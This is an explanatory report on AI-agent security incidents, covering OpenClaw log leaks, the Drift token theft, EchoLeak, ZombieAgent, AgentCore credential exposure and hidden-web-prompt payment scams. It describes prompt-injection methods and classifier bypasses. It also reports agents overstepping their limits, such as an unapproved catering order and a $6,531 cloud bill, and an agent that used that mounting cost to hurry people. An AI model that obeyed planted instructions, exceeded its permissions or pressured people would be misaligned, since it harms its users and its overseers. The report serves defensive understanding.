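If the agent that answered strangers had lacked permission to open the logs, they could not have extracted the logs from it by rewording their requests. This limit is easy to set for logs but harder for the names, because an agent needs addresses to send its pitches. The operators could have used one agent to hold the list and send the first email, and another to handle replies with access only to the current conversation. They could also have approved each reply themselves, but that would have removed much of the reason for using agents.

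According to the logs, another agent had placed a £1,426 ($1,900) catering order without approval and lost its email access as a result. Semafor doesn't report whether anyone paid the caterer. Semafor got the story from records supplied by an AI agent, and language models can make things up, but the operator doesn't dispute it in the published remarks. Removing the agent's email access afterwards was sensible because it changed a permission and not just an instruction.

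The operator was Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, who told Semafor that he was still experimenting. "It's great tech but it's very new," he said. He pointed to the small context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and said the agents couldn't distinguish between public and private conversation. The second explanation is more convincing. A small window could make a model lose track of a rule, but Gaskell had stated this rule earlier in the same correspondence, and a bigger window would not have shown the agent who was allowed to see the logs. Nazir blamed the technology in both explanations, but the operators had let an agent with access to everyone's correspondence answer mail from strangers.

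### "One trusted person per agent"

Steinberger replied to critics on the OpenClaw blog, writing that the software is built for "one trusted person per agent". Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools with them, and he described this as the intended design, "not a hidden auth bug". He advised groups and companies to use separate agents with separate credentials and to turn on the sandbox.

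He also complained about the quality of the criticism. The project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and its maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Some objected only that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do. But the maintainers were judging reports about their own work, and the 535 they accepted and published come to almost five a day, which is a lot for software that holds people's passwords.

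Email is a problem for Steinberger's principle because an agent that reads its owner's inbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address, even if only one trusted person is supposed to give it orders. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that instructions planted in such text could, in theory, lead OpenClaw to switch off its own security features. It calls this an "intrinsic byproduct" of an agent's power to act as its user, not a bug that a patch could remove. Steinberger's advice to split agents up is good, but owners who follow it give up some of the convenience that attracted them.

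His strongest complaint concerned *Agents of Chaos*, a paper for which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He wrote that they had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as if ordinary users had the same setup. He has a point about the guardrails, but ordinary users did get OpenClaw without a sandbox.

### What has changed since

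The project has fixed a good deal. It hired O'Reilly, one of the people who had found the hole in Moltbook, as its lead security adviser. In February 2026 it also began to scan every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code. OpenClaw blocks skills flagged as malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. When it announced the scanning, it cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can mislead an agent in plain language that contains no malicious code. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more harmful skills, two of which stole data from Macs.

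OpenClaw's security roadmap, from May, described another weak point. The software can ask for approval before it runs a command, but the requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes users turn them off so the work can continue. The developers were trying to make the requests rarer and more meaningful, but they declined to promise "risk-free agents".

Version 2.0, released at the end of August, addressed the open control panels. Its guided setup stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It also keeps passwords and keys that users enter on request out of the chat history and the text sent to the model, TechSpot reported. That would have helped the people whose OpenAI keys ended up in Moltbook messages, if they had used it, but not the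 reporters named in Gaskell's logs, because the software can't detect that a name is confidential.

OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default. Its new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register. Version 2.0 also lets several people share one agent session, but Pogorelec notes that its makers say the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

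In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The project fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which is also AI-written and summarises the project's own post. The auditors repeatedly found permissions that did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next, and checks that covered something other than what the agent then did. The audit was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI supports the project and employs Steinberger. Still, the audit is better evidence than the project's own assurances, because outside specialists looked for the faults.

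OpenClaw is now more than a hobbyist's tool. A non-profit foundation runs it with a full-time team, and OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new agents a week when it announced the foundation. By early November, OpenClaw's blog was presenting a version for companies with sensitive data and reporting that Microsoft had built its Autopilot product on the software. That month, Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, called it very useful but a major security challenge. Companies can at least employ people to set up separate agents and narrow permissions, but a private owner who installs OpenClaw at home has to know that the sandbox exists before they can turn it on.

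## Customer records stolen with the Drift chat agent's credentials

In August 2025, thieves copied customer records from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which store sales contacts, deals and support requests. They used access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. The tokens gave direct access to the records, so the thieves didn't need to deceive the agent or open a chat with it. Unlike most people who install OpenClaw at home, many of these companies had security teams, and some sold security products.

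### From a code account to customers' records

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Companies that connected Drift to their Salesforce records granted it access tokens, which Salesloft stored. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the thieves took both these tokens and the refresh tokens used to get new ones when they expire.

Most public information about the break-in comes from notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They summarise an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruders used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to download code and add a guest user. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens.

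Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or how they moved from there to Amazon, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. In a later summary, Mandiant mentioned the theft of "environment variable secrets", meaning passwords and keys kept in a program's settings. The intruders may have used one of these to get into the Amazon account, though Mandiant doesn't make that connection.

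Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thieves used the tokens on Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft detected a problem on 20 August, five months after the intrusion began, and worked with Salesforce to revoke Drift's tokens. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March, and used stole tokens* criticises the delay but slightly overstates it as six months.

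Salesloft at first said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to enter a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token held by Drift as compromised. Elastic, a software company, had received no warning when it checked its own systems and found one exposed email account.

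Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. In its final summary, it said the intrusion ended on 5 September, more than two weeks after it revoked the Salesforce tokens. In an August notice, it had reported no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. The 5 September date may mark only the shutdown, or it could mean the intruders still had some access to Salesloft's systems.

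### How many companies lost data

The widely repeated victim count comes from Google, which told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some later accounts dropped the word "potentially". Okta, which sells login security software, wrote in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that attackers had compromised the business applications of more than 700 entities. But CyberScoop counts Okta among the 700 targets, even though Okta lost no data.

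The figure is better read as the number of organisations at risk. BeyondMachines quotes Salesforce as saying that the theft affected only "a small number of customers", but Cloudflare, one of the victims, put the number in the hundreds. CyberScoop reported that by September 2025 nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors. Security companies may be overrepresented because their customers expect them to disclose breaches.

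### Why the thieves wanted support tickets

The thieves copied records of customers, users, sales deals and support requests. Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the copied data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A working key can give access to a customer's own systems.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, published an unusually detailed account. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and it kept its support tickets in a Salesforce account that Drift could access. The thieves first logged in on 12 August and spent hours on 14 August studying how the account was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of the support tickets in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare reconstructed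 the theft from other logs.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support tickets, but some paste them in anyway, for example in an error log. The ticket remains in the system after the problem is solved, and the key may still work. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. It also told customers to replace any other credentials they had shared in a ticket.

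The thieves appear to have tried out the keys they found. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where they got the token, but says it may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the thieves were using one victim's data against another within about a day of the first known theft.

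Zscaler, a cloud security company, lost business contact details, information about customers' licences and the text of some support cases. The data stolen from AppFolio, which makes software for the real estate industry, was more personal. According to Claim Depot, AppFolio notified authorities that the breach affected 72,444 people in the United States. Class Action U's *AppFolio Data Breach Lawsuit* (2025) lists Social Security numbers, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers among the data, and says there was no evidence of misuse. These people were customers of AppFolio's customers, and many had probably never heard of Drift.

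### Why one vendor's tokens opened so many accounts

Salesloft kept many companies' tokens in one place, so the thieves did not have to break into each company separately. Unless a customer had set further limits, the tokens also worked for anyone who held them, because Salesforce could verify that a token was genuine but did not check whether Drift was using it.

Okta had set such a limit. Its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, so Salesforce rejected the stolen token when the thieves used it from a different address. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep* found that other companies with this restriction also kept their Salesforce data safe, even when the thieves targeted them.

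The restriction was optional, as two-factor authentication was on Instagram, and took work to set up. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that a company setting it up needs information from every vendor whose software connects to its account. Many online services don't offer the setting at all. The thieves had also been inside Drift's own cloud environment. If they had managed to send their requests from there, the requests might have come from an approved address and got past the restriction.

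Bradbury prefers a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to the program that requested it. The program must prove its identity with a secret key each time it uses the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. Okta sells products that support this method, so the company benefits from recommending it, but the reasoning is sound. The method would have helped only if the thieves had not also stolen the key, which is hard to judge without knowing how Salesloft would have stored it.

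Some tokens stayed active after they were no longer needed. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but planned to keep its token until the end of August while it checked that nothing still used it. The thieves used the token before then, and Zscaler revoked it only when Salesforce alerted the company, a week after the thefts had ended. Trend Micro reports that SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, was also breached, apparently because nobody had deactivated its old token.

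The damage a stolen token can do also depends on what the token allows. After the theft, Cloudflare recommended giving outside software the least access it needs and never connecting a vendor through an administrator's account. An agent that takes enquiries from website visitors may need to create a contact record, but it probably does not need to copy years of support correspondence. Narrower permissions would have protected the tickets even from a thief with a valid token and an approved address.

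### Where each company placed the fault

Salesloft blamed the thefts on the compromise of its GitHub account, not on a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reported. That may be true of the chat software, but the intruders took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, and Salesloft was responsible for both that environment and the GitHub account. While Drift was offline, Salesloft improved its logging, shortened login sessions for internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum each function needed. The last change suggests that some privileges had been broader than necessary.

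Salesforce attributed the theft to "a compromise of the app's connection" and not to a vulnerability in its core platform, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Google's researchers agreed that the core platform was not at fault. That leaves open whether Salesforce should have let a token work from any IP address by default.

Cloudflare, by contrast, wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use," and apologised to its customers. Salesloft had more control over how the tokens were stored, but Cloudflare had chosen Drift, connected it to the account that held its tickets and decided what limits to set.

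Choosing a vendor carefully might not have been enough to protect customers. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. These questionnaires rely on what vendors report about their own security, and Curry still did not know how Salesloft stored the tokens. Salesloft bears most of the responsibility for losing them, but its customers had more control over how much damage a lost token could do.

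### Extortion and lawsuits

On 7 October 2025, Salesforce told customers that it would not pay a hacker who was threatening to publish stolen client data, according to Bloomberg News' *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025). Salesforce's email named the group ShinyHunters, and Bloomberg News linked the data to the Drift incident. This doesn't establish that ShinyHunters carried out the Drift theft. Google tracks the Drift thieves as UNC6395, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warned that a second group, UNC6040, was also stealing Salesforce data.

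The lawsuits are also hard to separate. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reports at least 14 against Salesforce in northern California by September, but not all of them concerned Drift. One early complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 1.1 Million or More* (2025), alleges that a breach in May 2025 exposed customers of the insurer Farmers. That was months before the thieves are known to have used Drift's tokens.

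In December 2025, a federal judicial panel declined to combine most of the data breach cases from around the country because they alleged separate attacks. It noted that most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025). A California judge did consolidate 13 class actions against Salesforce in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce asked for a dismissal in May, and the court scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to the court's page for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*. By early December 2026, there was no clear public record of a ruling or of any settlement over the Drift theft.

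A proposed class action in Georgia is more directly connected to Drift. It names Salesloft and AppFolio as defendants and concerns more than 72,000 people whose information AppFolio held, according to *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025). More claims may follow, because some victims learned of the theft late. Rankiteo's *Salesloft and OneDigital Investment Advisors* reports that OneDigital, an insurance and financial services company, began notifying people only on 8 April 2026, nearly eight months after the thefts.

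### Whether this was an AI failure

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, labelled the theft an AI supply chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through a supplier. CyberScoop also mentioned AI in its headline, *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI*. Okta called Drift a marketing automation tool in September and an AI-powered chatbot in November. Salesloft called Drift a chatbot and assured customers that its "AI Agents are not impacted", referring to separate research and email tools.

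The thieves sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so the language model played no part in the theft. They could have done the same with tokens from a newsletter program that had equal access. The case is therefore not evidence that AI models misbehave or are easy to manipulate.

The theft is still relevant to anyone deciding whether to use an agent. Agents become more useful as they gain access to more records and accounts, so companies have a reason to issue more tokens, and vendors end up holding more of them. A company that tested only what Drift might say to a website visitor would have missed the larger risk of stolen tokens. David C advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool an agent can use, and in this theft that was almost literally true.

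The danger extends beyond AI products. In November 2025, Okta reported that the controls that protected it in August had also kept it safe after a compromise at Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships.

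## Office assistants that can be made to leak files by hidden instructions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, answers employees' questions by searching their mail, documents and chats. In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak, through which one email from a stranger could have made Copilot send the stranger some of that material. The attack required the model to read the email and follow the instructions in it, whereas the thieves who used Drift's tokens didn't need a language model. Researchers have since found related weaknesses in other assistants. By 2026 criminals were also trying this technique, called prompt injection, but there is little public evidence that they have stolen anything with it.

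### How a stranger's email could reach company files

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak. Willison (2025) saw it as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Copilot had all three. It could draw on chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could send text for Copilot to read. Copilot's answers could also make the employee's browser contact an outside server, which is enough to send information out.

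When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a project, it searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picks up confidential documents along with a stranger's email containing hidden instructions, the model may carry out those instructions on the documents.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link. The Decoder wrote that Copilot scans email in the background. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. In both accounts, ordinary use of Copilot was enough for the attack to work, and the employee would have had little chance of noticing anything wrong.

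Fortune (2025) reported that Copilot has protections meant to limit users to their own files. These did little here because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot retrieved. Aim called this version of the confused deputy problem an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company led the model to retrieve and reveal data from inside it.

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. Reddy and Gujral describe three existing defences: a classifier that looked for planted instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved sites. Aim's researchers had to combine several bypasses to get past them. EchoLeak therefore differs from Meta's failure, where comparing two email addresses would have been enough to stop the thieves.

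Aim described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, and most headlines repeated the claim. But Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block EchoLeak's routes through the affected programs, but this failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes. Microsoft had a quick fix ready by April, but its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim went public. Microsoft applied the fix to its own service, so customers had nothing to install.

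Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had allowed it to fix the problem "before our customers were impacted". Microsoft also stated in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Adir Gruss of Aim told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer.

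Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's statement because Microsoft holds the records of what Copilot retrieved and sent. But Aim, which had every reason to publicise any victim it knew of, agreed that there was no sign of one. EchoLeak is best classed as a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, which is true in the sense that the researchers attacked a product companies were using, but doesn't mean that anyone used the exploit to steal data.

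The severity score is also easy to misread, because it reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow, whether or not anyone has tried. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, rates EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same score. Microsoft marked that flaw as not exploited and unlikely to be, and a statistical forecast on the same page put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about half a percent.

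In 2026, Microsoft disclosed two more Copilot flaws that could have leaked information, in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*. In both notices, Microsoft wrote that it had already fully mitigated the problem, that users had nothing to do, and that it was publishing the notice for transparency. Without such notices, customers of a cloud service would have no way of learning that these flaws had existed.

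### ZombieAgent and the thefts nobody can name

Other assistants had weaknesses similar to Copilot's. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the security company Zenity presented zero-click attacks on assistants from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce. In one, ChatGPT searched a user's connected Google Drive for keys and sent them to the attacker. In another, agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked entire customer databases. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches. Zenity said some other vendors declined to do so, calling the behaviour "intended functionality".

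The following month Radware (2025), another security company, announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which carries out long research tasks. Eight days after that, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a new set of flaws, later named ZombieAgent, to OpenAI. Babo had found ways around the protections OpenAI had added against such leaks.

ZombieAgent went further than EchoLeak. An attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that it leaked data in every later conversation, not just the one where it read the malicious file. The attack could also collect addresses from the victim's inbox and spread to them. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

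That day's entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), makes the much more serious claim that OpenAI patched the flaw "but incidents of data theft had already occurred". Like the monitor's OpenClaw entry, it is labelled "AI generated". It describes the harm as "realized, not just potential" but identifies no victim, date or stolen data.

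Radware's account doesn't support the claim. It describes what Babo demonstrated and what an attacker could do, and its timeline lists no attack by anyone else. SecurityWeek likewise wrote that attackers "could" exploit the flaws. The software that generated the OECD entry may have misclassified the researchers' test as a theft.

It may also have picked up a sentence from a press release (Radware, 2026), in which Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president for threat intelligence, says that companies' limited view of what their agents do creates a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". The release's legal text quotes this passage as an example of a "forward-looking" statement, a category that covers plans, beliefs and opinions rather than historical fact.

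There is no public record of a theft through ZombieAgent, and the OECD entry is not evidence of one. Thefts may still have gone undetected. Radware points out that the data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer would have found no trace on its own network. OpenAI is better placed to know whether any thefts occurred.

### Four findings in ten days

In July 2026, four teams published work on agent security within about ten days. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argues that they all found the same flaw, but only one of the findings closely resembles EchoLeak. In that study, researchers emailed instructions to an inbox they had connected to an agent. In more than half of their attempts, the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. The emails had passed the ordinary spam filters.

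Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click to make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, start one of its built-in tasks, such as reading mail. The assistant didn't check that the click was real, so the flaw is closer to Meta's missing check than to hidden text. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity under the default settings, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. Manifold said it told Anthropic in May and that the flaw still worked eight releases later.

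Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep tampered with a model itself. They needed only ten bad training examples to make a freely available model write code with a hidden security hole. The training took about an hour and cost less than £75. A user who downloaded such a model would have no practical way to detect the change.

The remaining study, by PromptArmor, was a survey rather than an attack. It tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, and four of the new ones could destroy data. A company that approved the earlier version might not know about these additions. This is relevant to EchoLeak because each new tool may give an assistant access to private data, or a means of sending data out, that it previously lacked.

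The Next Web reports no victims in any of the four cases. Its conclusion that "in each case the model behaves" overstates how well the models behaved, since one agent saved a stranger's instructions as its own notes and another model had been poisoned from the start.

### One chat, every agent in the account

In October 2026 Zenity disclosed a weakness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run their own agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a stranger who could chat with one public agent could obtain that agent's temporary cloud credentials with a single message. By default, these credentials worked for all the AgentCore agents in the same Amazon account and region. If a company ran a public customer service agent alongside an internal one for its personnel department, a stranger chatting with the first could gain access to the second, including its private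 conversations, source code and stored keys.

The agent carried out a request typed straight into the chat, so the attacker did not need to hide anything in a document. Cornelißen notes that only the first step was new, and that cloud specialists have known the rest of the pattern for years. The damage came from permissions. Where a customer had given each agent its own narrow permissions, a thief would have got no further than that agent.

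Amazon told journalists that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". It had made the first step harder in February 2026, and in April it closed Zenity's first report as merely "informative". Zenity reported the broad default permissions in January and found them unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, Amazon had cut them back considerably, so an agent could no longer call other agents or read their private conversations.

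Amazon is right that its customers could have set narrower permissions themselves. But the default applies to every customer who doesn't, and Amazon evidently came to think it was too broad. Nobody has reported a theft, and Zenity itself wrote that the flaws "gave researchers access". Zenity sells a security product for AgentCore, so it has a commercial interest in alarming AgentCore's users, but Amazon's changes suggest that the problem was real.

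### What criminals have tried

Zscaler, the security company that lost customer data in the Drift theft, has published better evidence of criminal interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, its July 2026 report, describes two live campaigns that used websites with text that human visitors could not see but AI agents would read.

One site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency. It showed human programmers the same offer. Zscaler traced ten GitHub projects, each linked to a similar site, to the same person or group. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the real one.

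Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models in turn. Four paid the fake licence fee: two of Meta's 2024 Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The money was not real. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had told the agent to choose which tools to use. The same four models might have done no harm in an agent that asks its user before each payment.

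Whether a model accepted the fake DeBank site depended on what else it could see. No model accepted the fake when the official site was also available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other material came from elsewhere on the web, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site.

Zscaler's test showed that some models would pay, but not that anyone's agent had done so, although Zscaler wrote that it demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the site's price, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier schemes. SC Media also reported that no payment matched the small sum requested. This is fairly good evidence against successful cryptocurrency payments, but not against card payments, which would not have gone through the wallet.

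OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another machine-written entry from the OECD's monitor, reports that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses". Its source, Zscaler, established no such losses. The software that wrote the entry again seems to have merged a laboratory result with the live websites.

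Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspected that the price was low on purpose. He told SC Media that a payment of a few dollars is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or make the user suspicious, and that it fits within agents' typical spending limits. If so, a spending cap would not have prevented the payment, though it would limit how often an agent could repeat it. A list of approved payees would be more effective against this trick. Few people investigate a $3 loss, which may also help explain why no victims have come forward.

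Other researchers have also found planted instructions on live websites. Unit 42 reported its own observations in *Fooling AI Agents*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* refers to an earlier discovery of ten more. So criminals were certainly attempting prompt injection by 2026, but how often it has worked is unknown.

### What a vendor's fix removes

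When a vendor patches an assistant that it hosts, it closes a known route for every customer at once. This is an advantage over OpenClaw, whose owners must each update their own copy. Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon all closed or narrowed the routes that researchers showed them, and for EchoLeak and ZombieAgent they did so before the details became public.

A patch of this kind usually blocks one leak without removing the combination of access that made it possible. After the fix, Copilot could still read both strangers' emails and confidential files, because customers pay for a product that can read both. The patch does not separate instructions from data either, a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also identifies as the source of prompt injection. The clearest example is ZombieAgent, a way around OpenAI's new protections that Babo reported little more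 than a week after ShadowLeak became public.

Cornelißen observes that a false entry in an agent's memory stays there, unlike stolen cloud credentials, which expire within hours. A patch that prevents new false entries does not by itself remove old ones, so somebody also has to find and delete them.

Vendors reply that they rely on several layers of defence rather than a single patch. Microsoft said after EchoLeak that it was adding further measures to Copilot. Independent testing gives some support for such layers. When Unit 42 attacked a demonstration system of four cooperating agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform, Amazon suggested switching on its built-in filter for malicious prompts, and Unit 42 confirmed that the filter stopped all of the attacks. But as far as its account shows, Unit 42 had not designed those attacks to defeat the filter. Aim's researchers did set out to get past Microsoft's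 classifier, and they succeeded. A filter is likely to do better against attacks its makers have seen before than against an attacker who keeps looking for a way around it.

The vendors who told Zenity that a weakness was "intended functionality" were making an uncomfortable argument, but one with some merit. An assistant has to read mail from outside the company to be much use for handling mail, and it has to search internal documents to help with most office questions. The ability to send data out is often the easiest of Willison's three ingredients to give up, because few users need their assistant to contact unknown servers while summarizing. When users do need it, for example to have the assistant send mail for them, the vendor can make the assistant ask first. That slows the assistant down, and The Next Web remarks that speed is what the industry is selling.

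## A $6,531 cloud bill for a network scan that could not succeed

In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a $6,531.30 bill with Amazon's cloud service in about a day while preparing to scan a hobbyist computer network called DN42. Its operator had asked for an index of the network, and the agent rented far more equipment than the job justified. Nobody had stolen its credentials or hidden instructions in its email. The main account comes from Lan Tian, a network engineer and DN42 member, who published it on 13 May.

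### An index of DN42

DN42 is a small-scale imitation of the internet's backbone. Its members link their machines over encrypted connections and run the same routing technology as large internet providers, often to learn how it works. Newcomers follow a guide and submit their own registration to a shared online repository.

On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request there. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user, JertLinc, wanted it to join DN42, get fully connected and index the network. It asked an administrator to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud would expire.

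DN42's members told the agent to read the guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it couldn't write code without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask for permission. It later submitted its own proposal.

Oddly, the operator required the agent to ask before adding an entry to a registry, where members could review and reject it. But the agent had full access to the Amazon account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, and the operator learned what the agent had rented there only from a credit card charge.

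Some members worried about the word "index", which they took to mean a port scan. A port scan sends messages to many machines to find out which services they run, and both attackers and researchers use it. Lan Tian writes that such scans are fairly common on DN42 and that many members don't mind them, since a scan from outside can reveal a badly configured firewall. People who run one usually announce it first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed, as DN42's policies require. So the operator had asked for something DN42 allows, and a careful newcomer could have done it without upsetting anyone.

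### Five servers and their copies

The agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, InfoQ reports. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across several machines, and functions that Amazon runs on demand. The plan was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". The agent had not yet finished the code for the scan.

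A one-off scan can stop and resume, so it doesn't need the redundancy that is worth paying for when a service has to stay up, such as a bank's website. The speed was also unnecessary, and it could have done harm. Most DN42 members run small rented servers, so if the scan had worked as designed, 20 gigabits per second of traffic could have knocked many of them offline, along with parts of the network the scan was supposed to index.

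The agent then increased the bill by duplicating the whole set-up. It had described the equipment in a template, which Amazon's software uses to create everything listed, and it applied that template several times. Meanwhile it told DN42's members that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It used the cost to hurry them, when it could have switched the servers off until it needed them.

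The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, when the bill had reached $6,531.30, an average of $272 an hour. Members of the community estimated that the job could have run on a server costing $5 a month. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29 percent of the original.

At the same average rate, the bill would have reached about $45,700 in a week. The key's expiry date would not have prevented this, because servers already rented keep running and costing money until someone turns them off.

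### Why the scan was hopeless

DN42 uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in which each address is 128 bits long. The discussion with the agent concerned fd00::/8, a block reserved for private networks. Every address in the block starts with the same 8 bits, and the other 120 can vary, so the block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶.

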